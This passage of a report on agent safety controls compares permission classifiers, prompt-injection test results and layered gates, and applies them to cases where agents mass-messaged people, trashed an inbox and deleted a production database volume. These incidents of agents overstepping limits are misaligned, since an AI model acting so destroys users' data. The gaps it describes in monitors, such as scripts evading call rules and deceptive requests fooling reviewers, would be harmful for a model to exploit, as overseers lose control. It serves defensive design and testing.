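| Receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its calls |
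| Stops the agent after | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |

Unlike auto mode's classifier, auto-review can check a claim against an earlier result, but an attacker's text in that result can also reach the reviewer. Auto-review also doesn't review destructive commands that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent might delete the wrong project files without triggering a review.

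Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but not that the approvals were right, since users approve almost everything. In tests with artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attempts. The rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers thought many of those misses were not serious. These percentages can't be compared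 with Anthropic's because the two companies used different cases.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison.

| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
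| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no permission checks | 19.03% |

Auto-review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test can't show how much its classifier adds. The results also don't show that the Claude models are immune, because the attacks were not adapted to them and, with only 72 different scenarios, the success rate on new ones could still be a few percent. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

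Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant human approval but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands, and would prefer to deny agents access to harmful tools and private data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their tests, attackers sometimes misled it into approving a command, and a deliberately deceptive model could write a request that looked harmless.

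### Which calls to keep for a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. Reviewing one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth routine prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of preference, but they show that users don't approve everything they see.

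Companies that use auto mode often combine it with fixed rules and occasional human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block recursive deletes outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. When an engineer at the payroll company Gusto works on production systems, he turns off auto mode and checks each call himself. Anthropic chose these customer stories, so they illustrate possible arrangements but don't show how well those arrangements work.

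A user can also state a temporary limit in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier then blocks pushes, but it can lose the instruction if compaction removes that message. Summer Yue believes her agent lost an instruction this way. Anthropic recommends an "ask" rule for any limit that has to last.

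## Matching controls to harms and testing them

No single control can stop all six classes of harm, so an operator has to combine several. The table rates each control against each class. "Prevents" means a correct rule can refuse every harmful call of that kind. "Reduces" means some still get through. "Does not see" means the control lacks the information it would need. The ratings assume that the agent can't get around the control, and that its tools are narrow enough for a gate to read what each call does.

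| Class of harm | Instructions | Host filter | Request-reading proxy | Single-call rules | History-dependent rules | Approval or classifier | Service-side limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | reduces | prevents | prevents | prevents | reduces | reduces | does not see |
| Forbidden action on an allowed service | reduces | does not see | prevents | prevents | prevents | reduces | prevents |
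| Wrong object | reduces | does not see | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces |
| Excess volume | reduces | does not see | reduces | reduces | prevents | reduces | reduces |
| Harmful sequence | reduces | does not see | does not see | does not see | reduces | reduces | does not see |
| Harmful content | reduces | does not see | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | does not see |

If the agent has a shell, any "prevents" rating for single-call and history-dependent rules in the harness drops to "reduces", because a script can hide the destination, the operation and the number of messages. The ratings for proxies and services stay the same, because the script's requests still have to pass through them.

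A host filter helps only with wrong destinations, because it doesn't read what the agent sends.

A proxy can read the whole request, but even a request to fetch a page can carry data out. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell that tracks where an agent's data came from, therefore treats every request as an outgoing effect. An ordinary proxy checks each request separately, so it can't detect a harmful sequence. *Flowsh* gives its proxy a label for what the shell has read so far, which lets the proxy enforce a rule that depends on that history.

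No control fully prevents wrong-object errors, because the right object depends on what the user meant. A rule that looks up each volume can protect everything in production and still let the agent delete the wrong staging volume. A token limited to staging has the same weakness.

Harmful sequences are hard to prevent because an operator can't list every safe order of calls, even though they can list the permitted operations and refuse all others. History-dependent rules therefore catch only the sequences that somebody thought to describe. These rules are also only a partial defense against wrong destinations. For example, a rule may block an upload after the agent has read a secret but allow the same upload before then.

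A service can check only the requests sent to it, so a mail provider has no record that the agent has just opened the payroll file. The provider's sending quota limits volume, but the provider sets it to protect itself, and it may be far higher than one household needs.

### The three cases, control by control

Nobody has published the cause of Chris Boyd's 500 messages, so it is unclear whether an instruction would have helped. A host filter could only have blocked iMessage entirely, and a proxy could have done little more, because Apple encrypts the messages end to end. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the messages to strangers, and an hourly cap would have stopped most of those to Boyd and his wife. Approval prompts could have worked, but answering 500 of them would have been a burden. No limit in the messaging service stopped the messages. The simplest remedy is a small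 gate on the message tool that enforces both the recipient list and the cap. It works only if the agent can't send messages another way, such as by running a script.

Summer Yue's instruction to her agent failed. A host filter would have let the deletions through because the agent needed the mail service. A proxy could have allowed searches and refused requests to trash mail. A single-call rule could have done the same, but a script could have evaded it, since the commands in the screenshot Willison reproduced ran in a terminal. A history-dependent rule could have required Yue's approval for each batch, and an approval request showing "trash EVERYTHING in inbox" would have been hard to miss. The simplest control was read-only access to the mail account, which was all the agent needed to make suggestions. This would have worked only if the provider offered such access and no broader login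 remained on the Mac mini.

According to Crane, the project's safety rules did not stop the agent at PocketOS. A host filter would have helped only if the agent didn't need Railway's API. A proxy that read the request body could have blocked `volumeDelete`, and a rule on terminal commands could have caught that command. A history-dependent rule could have flagged that the token came from an unrelated file. A reviewer might have questioned the deletion without realizing that the volume was in production. On the service side, a narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour undo, announced on 1 May in Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), would have made it reversible. The easiest control was to remove the token from the project files, assuming that no other credential on the machine could delete production volumes. ITPro reports that Crane also faulted the API for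 not requiring confirmation, but that would have helped only if the agent couldn't confirm the deletion itself.

### Experiments that compare the levels

No published experiment appears to compare instructions, network filters and tool-call gates on the same deletions or bulk messages. The closest experiments compare two of the three at a time, mostly on data leaks.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), a planted instruction led an agent to leak data through a web request. Without defenses, the agent leaked data in every run. A stricter system prompt reduced this to two-thirds of runs. With a list of allowed domains, the agent still tried to leak data in every run, but none got out. These results support the ratings for wrong destinations but don't show what would happen with a harmful request to an allowed host.

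Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent access to classified files and an email tool, then planted an instruction to send top-secret data to an outside address. A prompt telling the agent not to leak data failed in all five trials. FORGE, their tool-call gate, can block such an email. Five trials of one scenario don't establish how often the prompt would fail elsewhere.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of agents that were supposed to use only some of their MCP tools. When the prompt was the only control, the rate of unauthorized calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered it to between 4.0% and 37.0%. When a proxy removed the other tools from the agent's list, the rate was zero, as one would expect.

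Dhuri planned to measure how often agents crossed a boundary with and without a rule file, and with and without a gate. An error in the run script put both groups behind the gate at the three boundaries that involved web requests, so the experiment can't show whether the rule file alone would have kept the agents from crossing. In a third group, which had an unrelated file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

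### An order of work for an agent with mail and database access

Accidents deserve at least as much attention as attacks. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, identifies 344 verified cases of damage by companies' AI systems between September 2023 and May 2026, and 188 of them involved no outside attacker. The sample includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show how common accidents or attacks are.

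Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers' email and looks up their orders in a database. The steps below start with controls that work even if the model misbehaves, and each step leaves fewer calls for the next one to check.

1. Remove the tools and keys it doesn't need. The agent can have separate tools to read the support inbox, send a reply, look up an order and change a delivery address, but no shell and no tool that runs arbitrary database queries. Its database account should be able to read orders and change only the address field, so that the database itself refuses anything else.
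2. Restrict hosts. Allow the model, the mail service and the database, and refuse other connections by default. The rules have to suit the task as well as the host. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training an AI model on programming tasks, found that a public package site needed for ordinary downloads also offered later versions of the same project, including the fix that the model was supposed to write. In the shop's case, the mail host might also serve the owner's private mailbox.
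3. Deny irreversible calls. The agent has no need to delete orders, and it can archive mail instead of deleting it. A sent email can't be recalled, so a rule should allow replies only to the address on the order.
4. Cap volume. Count recipients and changed orders, over both an hour and a day. Set each cap a little above the busiest ordinary period in the logs.
5. Route the rest to review. A classifier can check routine replies for private data. A person should decide the few cases where a mistake would be expensive, such as an address change on a valuable order.
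6. Write instructions for what remains, such as the tone of replies, what to do with an abusive message and when to hand over to a colleague. Mention the enforced limits too, so that the agent doesn't waste time trying forbidden calls.

### Why the miss rates of several layers don't simply multiply

If one control misses 10% of dangerous calls and another misses 17%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect only 1.7% to get past both. The correct formula is

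P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor equals B's overall miss rate only if the two controls fail independently.

If a text rule misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous calls, a classifier misses 170, and their failures are independent, 17 calls get past both. But suppose 80 of the calls run a script that was already in the project. Neither control reads the script, so both miss all 80. Among the other 920 calls, the rule misses 20 and the classifier misses 90. If those failures are independent, about two more calls get past both. The total is then about 82, almost five times as many, although each control's miss rate is the same.

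Railway's safeguards failed together because, according to Abdelwahab, the same old part of the API bypassed both the undo and the review and made the backups look unavailable.

A second control therefore helps most when it uses different information from the first. A token without permission to delete would stop all 80 scripts from deleting anything, whatever their code looked like. A second classifier that read the same transcript would probably miss most of them too.

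Published lists of safeguards don't include the numbers needed for such a calculation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews 452 safeguards, but its links between safeguards and attacks indicate only relevance, not effectiveness. An operator can estimate the overlap by running the same forbidden calls through each control separately and counting the calls that every control misses.

### How to test the controls

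The gate should start in log-only mode, in which it records a verdict on every call but doesn't enforce it. This period should be long enough to include rare jobs such as a month-end mailing. However, the operator should enforce rules against irreversible actions from the first day.

The next step is to replay recorded calls and read the refusals, which often reveals simple mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings. One string, "ack", was meant to find acknowledgments but also matched the names of some Slack tools. Other patterns misclassified harmless lookups as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised the share of successful attacks that their rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

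The next step is to plant forbidden calls, at least one for each class of harm and each route to the effect. These calls use disposable records and fake recipients, and they include ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Sending a call straight to the gate tests the rule, while giving a live agent a reason to make the call also shows what the agent does after a refusal. These tests can reveal that a control was never on. In a study of rule files, Yan found that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox blocked nothing unless the developer also turned on a strict setting or a managed restriction.

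Some weaknesses appear only under attack. Kekatos and colleagues' rule for payments to unknown accounts gave the same results on clean logs whether or not it had its protection against planted account records.

The test should also be as large as the real job. Summer Yue's trial on a small test inbox didn't reveal the problem that later occurred on her real one.

For each planted attack, record what stopped it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, uses four outcomes:

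- A: the model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task.
- B: the model starts the harmful action and then stops by itself.
- C: the model goes through with it, but a control outside the model blocks it.
- D: the attack succeeds.

A single attack success rate counts A, B and C the same way. If nearly every result is A, the test provides little evidence about whether the gate works, and switching to a less cautious model could reveal that it doesn't.

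Testers should check the outcome in records that the agent can't change, and confirm which controls were running. Dhuri found the error in the run script on 12 November, more than two weeks after the last run. The test environment also contained real API keys for four companies, and one agent printed all of them while listing its settings.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a control is reliable. If a control blocks all 100 varied forbidden calls in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Repeating the same call 100 times against a fixed rule provides no more evidence than trying it once.

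After that, audit each rule's precision:

precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

Precision is best calculated separately for each rule, because a good average can hide a bad rule. Small counts also need caution, since a rule with nine correct refusals out of nine could have a true precision of only about 70%. Precision also doesn't show whether a rule is worth keeping. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a fifth candidate gate, for basic economy bookings, was right in 15 of 18 refusals, yet removing it raised task success more than removing any other gate did.

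The last test measures lost work by running the same harmless tasks with and without the controls. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a basic version of this test, in which enforcement wrongly blocked 1.6% of 250 harmless runs. A fuller test would also count extra time, the minutes people spend on approvals, and unfinished tasks, since an agent can keep trying after a refusal and never finish.

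The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 12.4 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but by 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they involved the failures the gates prevent. To check whether gates caused a gain, they use the approximation

overall change ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × change in success on those tasks

In their main test, this gives 0.52 × 19.2, or about 10 of the 12.4 points. If most of a gain came from tasks where no gate fired, something other than the gates probably caused it.

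### What a benchmark and a log need to contain

Reddy and colleagues list five requirements for a benchmark that tests gates of this kind:

1. The agent makes structured tool calls, with arguments that a program can read.
2. The tools are policy-permissive, so a forbidden call runs without an error.
3. A program can decide whether a call breaks the policy from the arguments and the current records.
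4. The benchmark grades the final state of the records, which reveals damage that caused no error.
5. The tasks actually lead agents to break the policy.

They looked for a second benchmark that met all five requirements and didn't find one. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, came closest, but its tasks gave the agent little reason to break a rule, and only one of the five gates they tried on it fired. An operator's own test can have the same flaw, so if a gate never fires, the test may not have exercised it.

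A log needs enough detail for someone to apply rules that depend on earlier events to it later. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. The table gives example values for an imaginary agent that deletes a staging volume with the user's approval.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:05:12 on 1 December 2026 |
| `actor` | The maintenance agent |
| `tool` | `delete_volume` |
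| `action` | Delete |
| `object` | Volume 91be04aa |
| `recipient` | None (for a message or payment, the person who receives it) |
| `source` | The lookup that returned the volume's identifier |
| `approval_id` | The number of the user's approval for this deletion |
| `session_id` | The number of the current session |
| `state_before` | Active, in staging |
| `state_after` | Scheduled for deletion in 48 hours |
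| `trust_domain` | The hosting service's own records |

The harness has all this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The three collections of agent logs that Kekatos and colleagues examined for this purpose lack timestamps, approval and session numbers, the state before and after each call, and any label showing which data to trust.

An approval field will also stay mostly empty unless the agent asks for permission before it acts. In the 483 STAC attacks, users often sent several messages, but they gave permission before the harmful step only three times.
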